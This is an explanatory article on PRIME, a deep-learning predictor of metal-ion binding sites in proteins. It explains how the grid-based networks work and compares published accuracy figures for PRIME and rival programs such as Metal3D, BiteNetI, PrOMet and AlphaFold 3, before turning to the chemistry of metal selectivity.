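PRIME's structure stage, PRIME-probe, examines the atoms around each probe with a three-dimensional residual network. Networks of this kind represent a piece of protein as a three-dimensional grid that records the amounts of different kinds of atom in each voxel, much as a digital photograph records the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. *Spatiotemporal identification of druggable binding sites using deep learning* describes BiteNet, which uses voxels 1 Å wide and 11 kinds of atom. Its successor for ions, BiteNetI, spreads each atom over several voxels as a smooth blob whose width depends on the atom's size. Hokkaido University does not give the voxel size or the kinds of atom that PRIME-probe uses.

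Which surrounding molecules a model includes can affect its accuracy. *Multivalent ion binding site identification with structure-based deep learning* (Kozlovskii and Popov, 2026) introduced BiteNetI for 14 ions, including some that are not metals. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, adding water molecules from the crystal structures raised the model's average precision from 0.58 to about 0.70. This makes sense because water often supplies some of an ion's donor oxygens. The gain would not carry over to AlphaFold models, which have no water molecules.

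The main operation in such a network is called convolution. The network has many small sets of weights, known as filters, and moves each one across the grid. At every position, it multiplies the values in the voxels by the matching weights and adds up the results. For example, suppose five voxels in a row contain these amounts of oxygen:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0

A filter with the weights 1, −1 and 1, centred on the empty middle voxel, gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. Centred on either of the voxels that contain oxygen, it gives −1. The filter therefore produces its highest value at an empty spot between two oxygens, where an ion might sit. Training sets the weights, adjusting them from their starting values until the filters pick out arrangements that help the network predict metals.

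In three dimensions, a typical filter covers 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. With 11 kinds of atom, it has 297 weights. The network uses the same weights at every position, so it can recognize an arrangement of atoms anywhere in the grid without learning it separately for each place.

One small filter is too small to cover a whole metal-binding site, so the network applies further filters to the results of earlier ones. Each layer of 3 × 3 × 3 filters extends the region that a value depends on by one voxel in every direction. After ten layers, that region is 21 voxels wide. At a spacing of 0.5 Å, this is 10.5 Å, enough for an ion, its donors and some of the atoms behind them.

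Networks with many layers are harder to train. To adjust the weights in the early layers, the training algorithm has to pass information about the final error back through all the later ones, and the signal can shrink at each step. If each of 20 layers halved it, only about a millionth would reach the beginning. A residual network avoids this by adding a shortcut around each small group of layers:

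output = x + F(x)

Here x is the group's input, and F(x) is the change that its layers make. The training signal can travel back along the shortcut without shrinking, and a group can leave x almost unchanged if changing it wouldn't help. "Residual" refers to F(x), the difference between input and output, not to amino acid residues.

For each probe, PRIME-probe estimates the probability that the chosen metal binds there and predicts the ion's exact position. The probe only has to be close enough to the ion for the network to locate it. Hokkaido University does not explain how the network calculates this position.

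### Turning the protein around

Convolution can recognize an arrangement anywhere in the grid, but it can miss the same arrangement when it is rotated. In the example above, the two oxygens were to the left and right of the empty voxel. If someone turned the protein so that the oxygens were above and below it, the same filter would cover only empty voxels in the middle row and give 0 instead of 2. A grid network can therefore give different answers for the two orientations, even though the protein has not changed and its orientation in a PDB file has no biological meaning.

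One remedy is to train the network on rotated copies of each example, as Dürr and colleagues did for Metal3D. Another is to predict in several orientations and combine the results. PRIME's web service scores each probe in a fixed set of orientations, so it always returns the same sites for the same structure. Onoda Lab says that three orientations are enough to reach the published recall, and that a fourth and fifth add nothing. It does not report the effect on precision.

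BiteNetI combines 50 random orientations, according to its *Peer Review File*. The two programs differ too much for this to show that 50 is excessive. But each extra orientation means running the network again, so PRIME saves computation by needing only three.

Graph neural networks can avoid the problem altogether. PrOMet's scorer treats atoms and candidate points as nodes in a network and uses the distances and angles between them, which don't change when the protein is rotated. When Park and colleagues replaced the scorer with two other graph networks that make less use of this geometry, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.740 to 0.579 and 0.546. In 2023, Dürr and colleagues preferred a grid partly because they thought networks unaffected by rotation still needed too much computation to use with complete side chains. That reason is much weaker now that PrOMet includes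 the side-chain atoms.

### Training on structures before training on metals

Before training PRIME-probe on metals, Xu and Onoda pre-trained it on about 17,000 protein structures using self-supervised learning, according to Hokkaido University. The set was non-redundant, meaning it left out near-duplicates. Otherwise, proteins that appear hundreds of times in the PDB would have dominated the training.

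The university does not name the pre-training task. Other developers have trained structural networks to predict a hidden residue's identity from the surrounding atoms, a task similar to the one used to train protein language models. If the average structure had 300 residues, 17,000 structures would provide about five million examples, none of which would need to contain a metal. To do well, a network would have to learn regularities such as which side chains fit in a tight space and which occur near a negative charge. Much of this would also help it recognize metal-binding sites.

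Xu and Onoda then fine-tuned the network on probes from the earlier stage. The network began with the weights from pre-training, and further training adjusted them to separate probes near a recorded ion from the others. The developers of such a program have to decide how close is close enough. Hokkaido University does not give PRIME's rule, but PrOMet uses a gradual scale instead of a sharp limit:

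y = exp(−d² ÷ 5.77)

In this formula, d is the distance in Å from the point to the nearest metal, and y is the score the network should give. The score is 1 at the metal, 0.84 at 1 Å, 0.50 at 2 Å and 0.06 at 4 Å. A point that narrowly misses the metal therefore counts as a smaller error than one on the far side of the protein.

Fine-tuning on PRIME's own probes trains the network on the kinds of mistake it will later have to reject. Most of the wrong probes are close to residues that look capable of binding a metal, and these are harder to reject than random points in space. PrOMet's scorer lacked this preparation and performed badly when it had to judge unfiltered points after training only on filtered ones.

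When Xu and Onoda removed pre-training in an ablation test, which measures how much worse a system performs without one of its parts, accuracy fell. Hokkaido University describes pre-training on structures as essential to the improvement in accuracy, and the preprint's abstract says that pre-trained structure models "significantly enhance" it. Neither source gives the size of the effect or says whether some metals benefited more than others. Results for each metal would be useful because training examples are much scarcer for potassium than for zinc.

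Pre-training gives good reason to expect such a difference. It requires no metals, so if all 14 networks start from the same pre-trained weights, even the potassium network benefits from 17,000 structures. The university does not say whether the networks share these weights.

Models still seem to need training examples of the metal they are meant to find. When Park and colleagues trained PrOMet on zinc alone, it remained reasonably accurate for manganese, iron and copper, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 0.39 for calcium and 0.27 for magnesium. Dürr and colleagues found that Metal3D, also trained only on zinc, gave typical sodium sites a probability of about 5%, hardly distinguishable from background noise. These sites have two backbone oxygens among their donors. Training a separate network for each metal at least keeps the many zinc examples from crowding out the few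 for sodium and potassium.

### From many probes to one ion

Several probes usually surround a real site, and PRIME-probe may predict a slightly different ion position from each. PRIME removes low-probability predictions and groups the rest by position. By default, Onoda Lab's server merges predictions less than 3.0 Å apart into one site.

This distance works well when ions are far apart, but some proteins hold two or more close together. NDM-1, a bacterial enzyme, has two zinc ions 4.0 Å apart. Metal3D's probability map showed both, but with the default settings its grouping step placed only one. Dürr and colleagues obtained two by raising the probability at which the program starts to group voxels.

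KcsA, a potassium channel from a soil bacterium, is an even harder case. Hokkaido University uses its structure (PDB entry 1K4C) to illustrate PRIME. Four identical protein chains surround a central pore. Potassium ions pass in single file through the narrowest part of the pore, the selectivity filter, but the smaller sodium ions cannot. *Structural and Thermodynamic Properties of Selective Ion Binding in a K+ Channel* describes four binding sites in a row in the filter, where eight oxygen atoms around each ion replace the water molecules that normally surround potassium.

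Binding sites in ion channels are so close together that the default merging distance can fuse them. Suppose two neighbouring ions are 3.3 Å apart, and PRIME predicts each of them 0.2 Å too close to the other. The program then merges the two predictions, which are 2.9 Å apart, into one site, probably somewhere between the two real ones. A merging distance of 1.0 Å would keep both, so Onoda Lab recommends a value of about 1.0 Å for ion channels.

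A smaller merging distance isn't better for every protein. If two probes near a single zinc ion led to predictions 1.5 Å apart, PRIME would merge them at the default setting but report two ions at a setting of 1.0 Å. Users therefore need to know something about the protein before choosing a distance, which is easy for a well-known potassium channel but not for a protein of unknown function.

KcsA's donor atoms also make it difficult. Most are undistinctive backbone oxygens, and the eight around each ion come from four chains, two from each. PRIME runs on one chain at a time, so it has to recognize each site from only two donors. Hokkaido University nevertheless reports that PRIME accurately predicts the potassium sites inside the channel.

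The sequence may have made this task easier. *The Optimized Conformation Dynamics of the KcsA Filter as a Probe* explains that the donors come from a stretch of five residues (threonine, valine, glycine, tyrosine and glycine) that has hardly changed between bacteria and humans. This pattern will be common in the training data of a language model trained on many protein sequences, so PRIME-seq could give the five residues high scores and direct the probes to the right part of the protein, even though the geometry in a single chain is incomplete. Hokkaido University does not say whether Xu and Onoda kept KcsA and related channels out of the training data. The example shows that PRIME can handle closely spaced ions, but it gives little indication of how well PRIME would do on an unfamiliar potassium site.

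The number of sites is also unclear. In its English release, Hokkaido University says PRIME correctly predicts 14 metal-binding sites in the four-chain structure. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Model K+ Permeation Through the KcsA Channel* describes only six potassium ions: four in the filter, one in the cavity inside the channel and one just outside. The university does not list the 14, but some may be copies, because Onoda Lab says a site on a repeated chain can appear once for each copy.

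Biologists also disagree about how many of the four filter sites contain potassium at the same time. A crystal structure averages over many protein molecules, so a site that is full half the time appears as a weaker peak. *The structure of a potassium-selective ion channel reveals a hydrophobic gate* recounts that early experiments, which used thallium in place of potassium, pointed to about two ions in the filter. A later analysis of the same data concluded that all four sites were full. *Anomalous X-ray diffraction studies of ion transport in K+ channels* supported the higher number with measurements on potassium itself. But the simulations in *A Multi-Scale Approach*, which started with four ions in the filter and warmed the channel to roughly body temperature, ended with only two, in the middle sites. PRIME predicts where ions can bind, not how many are present at once, so four predicted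 positions in the filter would be correct either way.

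## How accurate PRIME is, and compared with what

Hokkaido University claims that PRIME achieves higher precision and recall across 14 metal ions than existing programs, including BioMetAll, Metal3D, LMetalSite and M-Ionic. The evidence in its Japanese release is a graph of recall against precision for each metal. The accompanying text does not give the size of PRIME's lead for any metal or the number of sites tested for each.

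The four named competing methods cover only part of PRIME's range. LMetalSite predicts sites for four metals and M-Ionic for eight, so each leaves out at least six of PRIME's 14. Dürr and colleagues trained Metal3D on zinc alone, and BioMetAll applies the same geometric test to every metal. None of the four is designed specifically for sodium or potassium, so outperforming them on those metals is a weaker achievement than outperforming them on zinc.

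### PRIME's published figures

Onoda Lab's server page reports PRIME's recall for zinc on a test set of 267 protein chains. PRIME found 78% of the recorded ions at sites formed partly by a neighbouring chain, and 88% of the rest. Only 4% of the ions are at these shared sites, so overall recall is about 88%. The server runs the published networks without retraining, so these figures should hold for the published method too.

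A recall of 0.88 is hard to judge because Onoda Lab does not report PRIME's precision on the 267 chains or how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

The 78% is better than one might expect, because PRIME runs on one chain at a time, so its input includes only half of a site that lies between chains. Hokkaido University lists such sites among the weaknesses of earlier programs that use structure alone. PRIME may do better because its sequence stage can recognize the binding residues in each chain. But the sample is probably small. If the 267 chains contained 400 zinc ions, only 16 would lie between chains, and the gap between 78% and 88% would be one or two ions. The 4% figure for sites between chains also applies only to zinc, whereas every site in KcsA's selectivity filter lies between chains.

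Hokkaido University also reports that PRIME found 9 of the 10 zinc sites in the human zinc-activated channel, a membrane protein that opens when zinc binds to it. This is a good result for one protein, but ten sites are too few to measure recall. Even if the sites were independent, finding nine would be consistent with a true recall from about 56% to nearly 100%. They are probably not independent, because channels in this family have five chains, and the ten sites may be just two sites repeated in each chain. The university does not say how many false sites PRIME predicted in the channel.

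### Why scores from different papers can't be lined up

PRIME's recall of 0.88 can't be reliably compared with the scores that other teams have published for its rivals. At least six teams have tested one rival, Metal3D, and their results differ greatly. *PinMyMetal* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpretable prediction of zinc ion location in proteins with ZincSight* (Mechtinger, Axel and colleagues, 2025) each compared Metal3D with the team's own zinc predictor. *Benchmarking Zinc-Binding Site Predictors* (Ciofalo, Laveglia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on apo structures.

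| Who tested Metal3D | Recorded sites | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dürr and colleagues | 189 zinc ions in 59 proteins | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| *PinMyMetal* | The same 189 ions | 0.624 | 0.412 |
| Kozlovskii and Popov | 132 zinc ions from the same set | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Mechtinger and colleagues | 86 zinc ions from the same set | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Park and colleagues | Several metals in other proteins | 0.372 | 0.758 |
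| Ciofalo and colleagues | 840 zinc sites in apo structures | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Much of the variation comes from which ions each team counted. Four of the teams used the 59 proteins that Dürr and colleagues had assembled. Kozlovskii and Popov left out ions with fewer than two protein residues within 2.8 Å, and ions present in only a small part of the crystal. Mechtinger and colleagues required at least three residues. Both rules are reasonable, because an ion that hardly touches the protein may be there only because the experimenters added a lot of zinc. But they raise recall without any change in the program. The 85 ions that Metal3D found in the original test are 45% of 189, but if all 85 met Kozlovskii and Popov's rule, they would be 64% of 132. *PinMyMetal* compares Metal3D's recall out of 189 sites with its own program's recall out of 205.

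The score threshold also affects the results. Mechtinger and colleagues compared programs at a recall of 0.85, which requires accepting many doubtful predictions, whereas Ciofalo and colleagues accepted Metal3D predictions only if their probability was at least 0.75. But the threshold alone can't explain why Metal3D found 85 ions with 9 false sites in the original test and 78 ions with 47 false sites in PinMyMetal's version. Lowering the threshold would have increased both the ions found and the false sites, so the two teams must also have counted differently. One possible reason is that Dürr and colleagues' method counts false predictions close together as a single error.

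Measured accuracy can also depend on how close a prediction must be to the ion to count as correct. At a recall of 0.85, Mechtinger and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 for Metal3D with a limit of 2 Å, and 0.77 with a limit of 5 Å. They consider 5 Å too lax because the two zinc ions of a paired site are typically only 3.4 to 3.9 Å apart, so a prediction for one could count as a success for the other. In Park and colleagues' test, however, relaxing the limit from 2 Å to 5 Å raised the number of sites Metal3D found by only 3%, from 2,017 to 2,072.

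The choice of metals had a much larger effect there. Metal3D's precision of 0.372 and recall of 0.758 on all metals give an F1 score of 0.50. On zinc alone, its best F1 was 0.82, almost the same as PrOMet's 0.83. Metal3D's two F1 scores use different thresholds, so the choice of metals doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, Metal3D's overall score is a poor guide to how well it finds zinc sites.

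Crystallization artefacts can distort precision as well as recall. Predicting a doubtful ion may count as a false positive if the testers have removed it from the answer key, and ignoring an artefact counts as a miss if they have left it in. No simple rule separates artefacts from biological ions well. Park and colleagues keep a site if it has at least three possible donor atoms within 3 Å. They checked this rule on sites that other researchers had labelled as biological or not. It kept 1,617 of the 1,921 biological sites but also 1,053 of the 2,823 others, so 39% of the sites it kept were artefacts.

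Similarity between training and test proteins can inflate scores, because a network may reproduce what it learned from a relative of the test protein instead of recognizing a new site. Park and colleagues excluded test proteins that shared more than 30% of their sequence with a training protein. Laveglia and colleagues did the same for MoM2, then compared three-dimensional structures and discarded another 60 chains. Kozlovskii and Popov allowed up to 90% sequence identity but excluded proteins with similar overall folds. Methods that use language models have a further problem, because the models' pre-training sequences may include the test proteins. This affects LMetalSite and M-Ionic, and may affect PRIME. Hokkaido University does not say how similar PRIME's training and test proteins were.

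Comparing a program that places ions with one that lists residues also requires a rule for converting ion positions into residues. Kozlovskii and Popov used two such rules to compare Metal3D with LMetalSite. On one set of zinc proteins, they counted every residue within 5 Å of a predicted ion as binding. On another, they used a limit based on the sizes of the atoms. Metal3D scored 0.49 on the first set and 0.74 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sets contain different proteins, but the 5 Å limit probably explains much of the gap, because it includes residues that are near the zinc without binding it. Xu and Onoda must also have needed a rule when they compared PRIME with LMetalSite and M-Ionic, but Hokkaido University does not explain what it was.

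PRIME's recall of 0.88 doesn't prove that it finds more sites than other programs. When Mechtinger and colleagues used a low threshold of 0.25, Metal3D found 75 of the 86 zinc ions in their test (87%) to within 2 Å, and ZincSight, which compares groups of residues with 42 templates, found 77 (90%). PRIME's test set may be harder, and its precision may be better. Researchers would have to run the programs on the same proteins with the same rules to find out.

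### A benchmark on structures without the metal

Ciofalo and colleagues tested five zinc predictors on 412 apo structures from the PDB. These contained 840 zinc sites from 87 families, whose locations were known from holo structures of the same or related proteins. They counted a prediction as correct if it included all of a site's binding residues, or all but one. Metal3D and its simpler companion Metal1D predict ion positions, so for these they took the residues within 3.8 Å of the predicted ion.

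They considered up to five predictions per structure. Some programs predicted the same site several times, and the benchmark counts each repeat as correct. The third column gives the precision after removing the repeats:

| Program | Precision | Precision without repeats | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMetAll | 15% | 9% | 18% |
| Metal1D | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| GASS | 32% | 22% | 47% |
| Metal3D | 54% | 51% | 30% |
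| MoM | 88% | 82% | 45% |

All five methods did worse than in their developers' own papers. Ciofalo and colleagues attribute this to the apo structures. In one family of sites, for example, four cysteines are close together in some structures and point in different directions in others. GASS and MoM did well on such sites because they rely on the distances between alpha and beta carbons, which move less. Metal3D, which uses every side-chain atom, did much worse. Levy and Rothlisberger (2026), in *Predicting unknown binding sites for transition-metal-based compounds in proteins*, found the same weakness when they used Metal3D to look for where metal-containing drugs bind. It identified at least one known site in every apo protein they tried, but its predictions were sensitive to side-chain positions.

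This matters for PRIME because its structure stage, PRIME-probe, also uses the atoms around each probe. Its sequence stage, PRIME-seq, doesn't depend on side-chain positions, so it might direct probes to the right region even when PRIME-probe then has to evaluate a distorted site. Only a test on apo structures could show how well the two stages work together.

MoM's lead calls for some caution. MoM comes from Ciofalo's own laboratory, and both MoM and GASS compare candidate sites with templates from MetalPDB, which also supplied the test sites. Their libraries may therefore contain holo versions of some of the test sites. The test is also uneven, since the four largest families supply 48% of the sites. MoM and Metal3D each returned predictions for fewer than 240 of the 412 structures.

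MoM2, the same laboratory's successor to MoM, had a precision of only 56% on apo structures, compared with MoM's 88% here. Yet Laveglia and colleagues report that this precision and MoM2's F1 score of 55.7% were the highest of the programs they compared. Repeated predictions probably explain the gap between MoM and MoM2. If they count as errors instead of successes, MoM's precision falls to 54%, slightly below MoM2's.

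### AlphaFold models and cryo-EM maps

Hokkaido University says PRIME also works well on AlphaFold2 models and cryo-EM structures, but gives no scores for either. Onoda Lab is more cautious. It warns that AlphaFold models are "apo-like", and its server marks every result based on these models.

Ciofalo and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view of AlphaFold models. They ran GASS, Metal3D and MoM on AlphaFold2 models of 67 yeast proteins, and also gave the proteins to AlphaFold 3, a newer version that can include metal ions in its predictions. None of the proteins had a relative with a known metalloprotein structure. Metal3D and MoM reached around 90% precision and more than 80% recall, far better than on the apo structures. Ciofalo and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold2 tends to place the side chains roughly where they would be with zinc bound.

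But nobody knew where the zinc sites in these proteins were, so Ciofalo and colleagues treated a site as real if at least two of the four programs predicted it. If two programs make the same mistake, this method counts it as a success for both, and it leaves out any site that all four miss. All four programs predicted 27 of the 62 sites that passed, which is fairly good evidence that those 27 are real. Another eight were predicted only by GASS and MoM, which both use MetalPDB templates and so are more likely to make the same errors.

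Comparisons with experimental structures give a better idea of what AlphaFold models cost. Mechtinger and colleagues examined 27 models of zinc proteins whose structures became public after AlphaFold2's training data ended. Most of the zinc-binding regions matched the experimental structures to within 1 Å, but two were more than 3 Å off. This supports Ciofalo's view for zinc. For other metals, the evidence is less encouraging. Kozlovskii and Popov (2026), in *Supplementary Information for Multivalent ion binding site identification with structure-based deep learning*, ran BiteNetI on experimental structures and on AlphaFold2 models. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones:

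| Metal | Experimental structures | AlphaFold2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Copper | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Iron(III) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Manganese | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Calcium | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Sodium | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Magnesium | 0.44 | 0.27 |

When the other method was run on AlphaFold2 models instead of experimental structures, its accuracy barely changed for copper but fell considerably for calcium and magnesium. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because the experimental structures were holo (metal-bound) structures. PRIME's accuracy could fall less, since it also uses the sequence, but a general statement that it works well on AlphaFold2 models could hide large differences between metals.

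Park and colleagues found that PrOMet lost only a little accuracy on AlphaFold 3 models made without metals, whereas Metal3D lost more. They tested 200 proteins, using only models whose side chains near the metal were within 3 Å of their experimental positions, so the result applies to good models. When PrOMet failed on a model but succeeded on the crystal structure, the model's side chains were usually badly placed, with fewer than three donor atoms near the site.

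The evidence is mixed on whether predictors are as accurate on cryo-EM structures as on crystal structures. Kozlovskii and Popov tested BiteNetI on 1,051 cryo-EM structures with a resolution of 3 Å or better. Its average precision for locating ions was 0.612, compared with 0.614 on crystal structures. PrOMet's precision fell from 0.78 on crystal structures to 0.54 on cryo-EM structures, although its recall rose slightly. Park and colleagues included less detailed maps in their test of PrOMet, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Some of the sites counted as false may also be real ions that the researchers who built the structures could not see.

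### BiteNetI and its reviewers

BiteNetI is a close alternative to PRIME because it also covers 14 ions, though three of them (chloride, phosphate and sulphate) are not metals. Kozlovskii and Popov compared it with other programs, but not with PRIME, on two established benchmarks, MIonSite and IonCom. They trained separate versions of BiteNetI on each benchmark's training data.

BiteNetI's lead over LMetalSite, which uses only the sequence, depends on the metal. On IonCom, its average MCC over four metals was 0.669, and LMetalSite's was 0.661. The individual scores show where that small lead comes from:

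| Metal | BiteNetI | LMetalSite |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Zinc | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Magnesium | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Manganese | 0.69 | 0.75 |

LMetalSite scored higher for three of the four metals. This seriously challenges the idea that a program needs an experimental structure to identify binding residues, though LMetalSite can't predict where the ion sits. On MIonSite, BiteNetI scored higher for all four metals, but for zinc only by 0.843 to 0.836. The 0.836 is the score LMetalSite's developers published. Kozlovskii and Popov got 0.79 when they ran LMetalSite on the same proteins, which would widen BiteNetI's lead from 0.007 to about 0.05.

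BiteNetI outperformed Metal3D on the 132 zinc ions from Metal3D's own test set, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.76 and 0.68 for Metal3D. Some of these proteins resembled ones in BiteNetI's training data. When Kozlovskii and Popov removed them, leaving 51 ions, BiteNetI's lead in recall grew, with BiteNetI at 0.92 and Metal3D at 0.69. The exact figures are uncertain with so few ions, but BiteNetI's lead can't come from memorizing similar proteins.

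Many of these comparisons exist only because a reviewer demanded them. According to the *Peer Review File*, the first version of the paper did not compare the method with Metal3D and left LMetalSite out of its main graphs. The reviewer called the benchmarking inadequate and suspected that BiteNetI offered no consistent improvement over LMetalSite. In response, Kozlovskii and Popov added comparisons with Metal3D, AllMetal3D (its extension to other metals), M-Ionic and a program that combines a language model with a graph network. They also put LMetalSite in the main graphs. The reviewer then recommended acceptance.

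They tried to include five other programs in the comparison but gave up on each. One came without its trained weights, for example, and another lacked a working script for making predictions. Outsiders can't check a program's published scores if they can't run it. They can run PRIME, because Onoda Lab offers its code under an open licence as well as the free server.

The same reviewer questioned whether one of BiteNetI's main innovations worked. When two structures of nearly the same site contained different ions, Kozlovskii and Popov copied each ion into the other structure, which doubled the number of training sites. In their results, average precision was slightly lower with the copied ions (0.545) than without them (0.576). They agreed that the copies did not improve overall accuracy, and now present them as a way to keep the training labels consistent.

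Another reviewer asked whether BiteNetI had learned chemistry or memorized familiar proteins. Kozlovskii and Popov responded with two experiments. In one, they replaced an aspartate that helps hold calcium in calmodulin, a protein with four calcium sites. Laboratory work had shown that replacing this aspartate in all four sites severely disrupts binding. BiteNetI's average score fell, as it should, from 0.91 to 0.62, but this was still above its usual threshold of 0.5, so the program would often still have predicted calcium at the damaged sites.

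The other experiment concerned a sodium site in a large family of cell-surface receptors. Kozlovskii and Popov retrained BiteNetI without any of these receptors and tested whether it could find the sodium. Its confidence was low in most structures, but much higher when they added the water molecules visible in the best crystal structures. The claim that PRIME predicts sodium well therefore deserves particular scrutiny on structures that contain no water.

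Small test sets make such claims even harder to check. The MIonSite benchmark has 69 zinc proteins but only three for potassium and one for sodium. AllMetal3D scored higher than BiteNetI on that sodium protein (0.83 to 0.72), but BiteNetI scored higher on the 78 sodium proteins in IonCom (0.49 to 0.31). A graph with one point per metal, like Hokkaido University's, gives a result from one protein the same visual weight as a result from dozens.

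### PrOMet

Park and colleagues published PrOMet in October 2026, two months after Hokkaido University announced PRIME. They compared PrOMet with BioMetAll, Metal3D and M-Ionic, three of the programs that PRIME is reported to outperform, but not with PRIME. Ciofalo's benchmark came too early to include PRIME. None of these comparisons therefore shows how PRIME performs when other researchers test it.

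PrOMet achieved 65.0% precision and 80.0% recall across all metals when predictions had to fall within 2 Å, well ahead of Metal3D, which came second. PrOMet also identified binding residues better than M-Ionic, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.791 against 0.617.

Most of PrOMet's advantage over Metal3D comes from its wider training. Its lead is largest on calcium and magnesium, the two metals on which it performed worse when Park and colleagues trained it only on zinc. Metal3D placed the ions it found slightly more precisely, with a median error of 0.48 Å compared with PrOMet's 0.62 Å, but PrOMet found 323 more ions.

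Any reasonably good program trained on data for calcium, sodium and potassium should beat Metal3D on those metals. A clear lead for PRIME on zinc would be more impressive, because Metal3D was built for zinc and PrOMet only barely beat it there. PRIME, BiteNetI and PrOMet all outperform Metal3D according to their developers, but each lead was measured on a different test, so these results can't be used to rank the three.

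### AlphaFold 3 as a rival

AlphaFold 3 can predict a protein's structure and the positions of its metal ions together, which raises the question of whether specialist programs are still necessary. Unlike them, it requires the user to specify which ions to include, and how many, before it predicts their positions.

To test for false predictions, Park and colleagues asked AlphaFold 3 to add one zinc ion to each of 316 proteins with no recorded metal. It placed the ion with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in 45 proteins (14%), and at least 90 in 10 (3%). PrOMet predicted a metal site in 26 of the same proteins (8%) at a probability threshold of 0.8. Park and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3 often overestimates metal binding. But these results don't show that PrOMet is better at rejecting false sites, because AlphaFold 3 predicted metal in more proteins than PrOMet at the confidence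 level of 80 and in fewer at 90. Some of the predictions may also be correct, as Park and colleagues inspected PrOMet's 26 cases and thought many of the sites looked capable of holding a metal.

Park and colleagues also tested 82 proteins with one recorded metal site each. PrOMet's best prediction had both the right place and the right metal for 45% of them, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3. Much of this gap comes from choosing the metal. When they ran AlphaFold 3 separately with each of seven metals, its most confident prediction was in the right place for 49% of the proteins. PrOMet worked from structures that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, so the two can be useful together.

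The main objection to comparing PRIME with AlphaFold 3 is that AlphaFold 3 was trained to predict how given molecules fit together, not to decide whether a metal belongs there. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it explains the false zinc sites. Two of BiteNetI's reviewers raised the same objection when Kozlovskii and Popov compared BiteNetI with AlphaFold 3. BiteNetI starts from a finished structure, while AlphaFold 3 also has to predict the structure.

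One of these reviewers added that AlphaFold 3's training data probably included some of the test proteins, which would give it an unfair advantage, and suggested testing only on structures released after the training cut-off. Kozlovskii and Popov replied that they could not, because the details of the training data were not public. Park and colleagues, however, give the cut-off as 30 September 2021. Their comparison is fairer in this respect because they used only test structures released after 13 January 2023.

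Kozlovskii and Popov accepted the reviewers' criticism and promised to stop claiming that BiteNetI "surpasses" AlphaFold 3. The published paper says the comparison is not fair, but its introduction still uses the word. The evidence for its claim of a clear improvement on potassium is also weak. BiteNetI scored 0.82 and AlphaFold 3 scored 0.63 on MIonSite's three potassium proteins, but on IonCom's 53, AlphaFold 3 scored higher, with 0.66 to BiteNetI's 0.53.

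Given this objection, these tests are a poor measure of how well AlphaFold 3 performs the task it was designed for, but they are still useful to a biologist who wants to know whether a new protein binds a metal. AlphaFold 3 requires the biologist to guess the answer first, while PrOMet and BiteNetI do not. PRIME falls in between, because the user chooses which metals to look for but not how many ions there are. Hokkaido University does not name AlphaFold 3 among the programs that PRIME outperformed.

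## Telling one metal from another

The question "Which metal binds here?" can refer to the metal the site binds most tightly, the one it holds in the living cell, the one researchers recorded in the deposited structure, or the one a program scores highest. These can differ even for one protein. *Assessing Metal Ion Assignment Accuracy in Protein Data Bank Models* (Snell, Grime and colleagues, 2026) describes an enzyme from the bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis* that processes vitamin B1. Its deposited structure originally contained magnesium, which biochemists think such enzymes normally need. But the protein sample contained iron, and iron fitted the X-ray data better, so the PDB entry now lists iron.

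Most sites bind iron more tightly than magnesium, so the iron may have entered the protein while the laboratory was producing it. Under the corrected entry, a program's prediction of magnesium for this enzyme would count as wrong instead of right, although magnesium is probably the metal the enzyme uses in the cell.

### Why some metals bind more tightly

Small, highly charged ions attract donor atoms more strongly. Calcium and sodium ions are almost the same size (radii of 1.00 and 1.02 Å with six donors), but calcium has twice the charge. Magnesium has the same charge as calcium but is smaller, at 0.72 Å. Zinc has the same charge as magnesium and almost the same radius (0.74 Å), yet it usually binds proteins far more tightly, so size and charge don't explain everything.

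Chemists also classify ions and donor atoms as hard or soft. Hard ones hold their electrons tightly, while soft ones have electron clouds that distort easily. Ions bind best to donor atoms of the same kind. Sodium, potassium, magnesium and calcium ions are hard and bind best to oxygen. Mercury, cadmium and singly charged copper ions are soft and bind best to sulphur. Zinc and the doubly charged ions of iron, cobalt, nickel and copper are in between, which is why the zinc in MetE can bind sulphur, nitrogen and oxygen at once.

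For the doubly charged metals that cells use most, the strength of binding usually follows the Irving–Williams series:

Mg < Mn < Fe < Co < Ni < Cu > Zn

In the Irving-Williams series, copper binds most tightly and magnesium least. Zinc binds more weakly than copper, but *Metalation calculators for E. coli strain JM109 (DE3)* points out that the series does not rank zinc against the other metals.

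Proteins are flexible, especially when newly made, which makes it harder for a site to override this order by fitting only one size of ion or one arrangement of donors. A competing metal can also bind using just some of the intended donors, or others nearby. Osman and Robinson (2022) show in *Protein metalation in a nutshell* that four proteins that need different metals all bind metals in a similar order of affinity. According to *Protein metalation in biology*, calculations indicate that every protein site for a single magnesium ion binds zinc orders of magnitude more tightly than magnesium. The metal that binds a site most tightly is therefore often the wrong one for the protein's function.

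### How a cell loads the weaker metal

Cells solve this problem by keeping the tightest-binding metals scarce. *Metalloproteome plasticity* puts the concentration of free copper in bacteria at about 10⁻¹⁵ moles per litre or less, and that of free magnesium at about 10⁻³. If the two metals compete for the same site, the result depends on both binding strength and concentration:

sites with Mg ÷ sites with Cu = (K<sub>Mg</sub> × [Mg]) ÷ (K<sub>Cu</sub> × [Cu])

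Here K is the association constant, which is larger for tighter binding, and square brackets mean the concentration of free ions. Suppose a site binds copper a billion times more tightly than magnesium. At equal concentrations, only about one site in a billion would hold magnesium. But the cell has 10¹² times as much free magnesium as free copper, so sites with magnesium would outnumber those with copper by 1,000 to 1.

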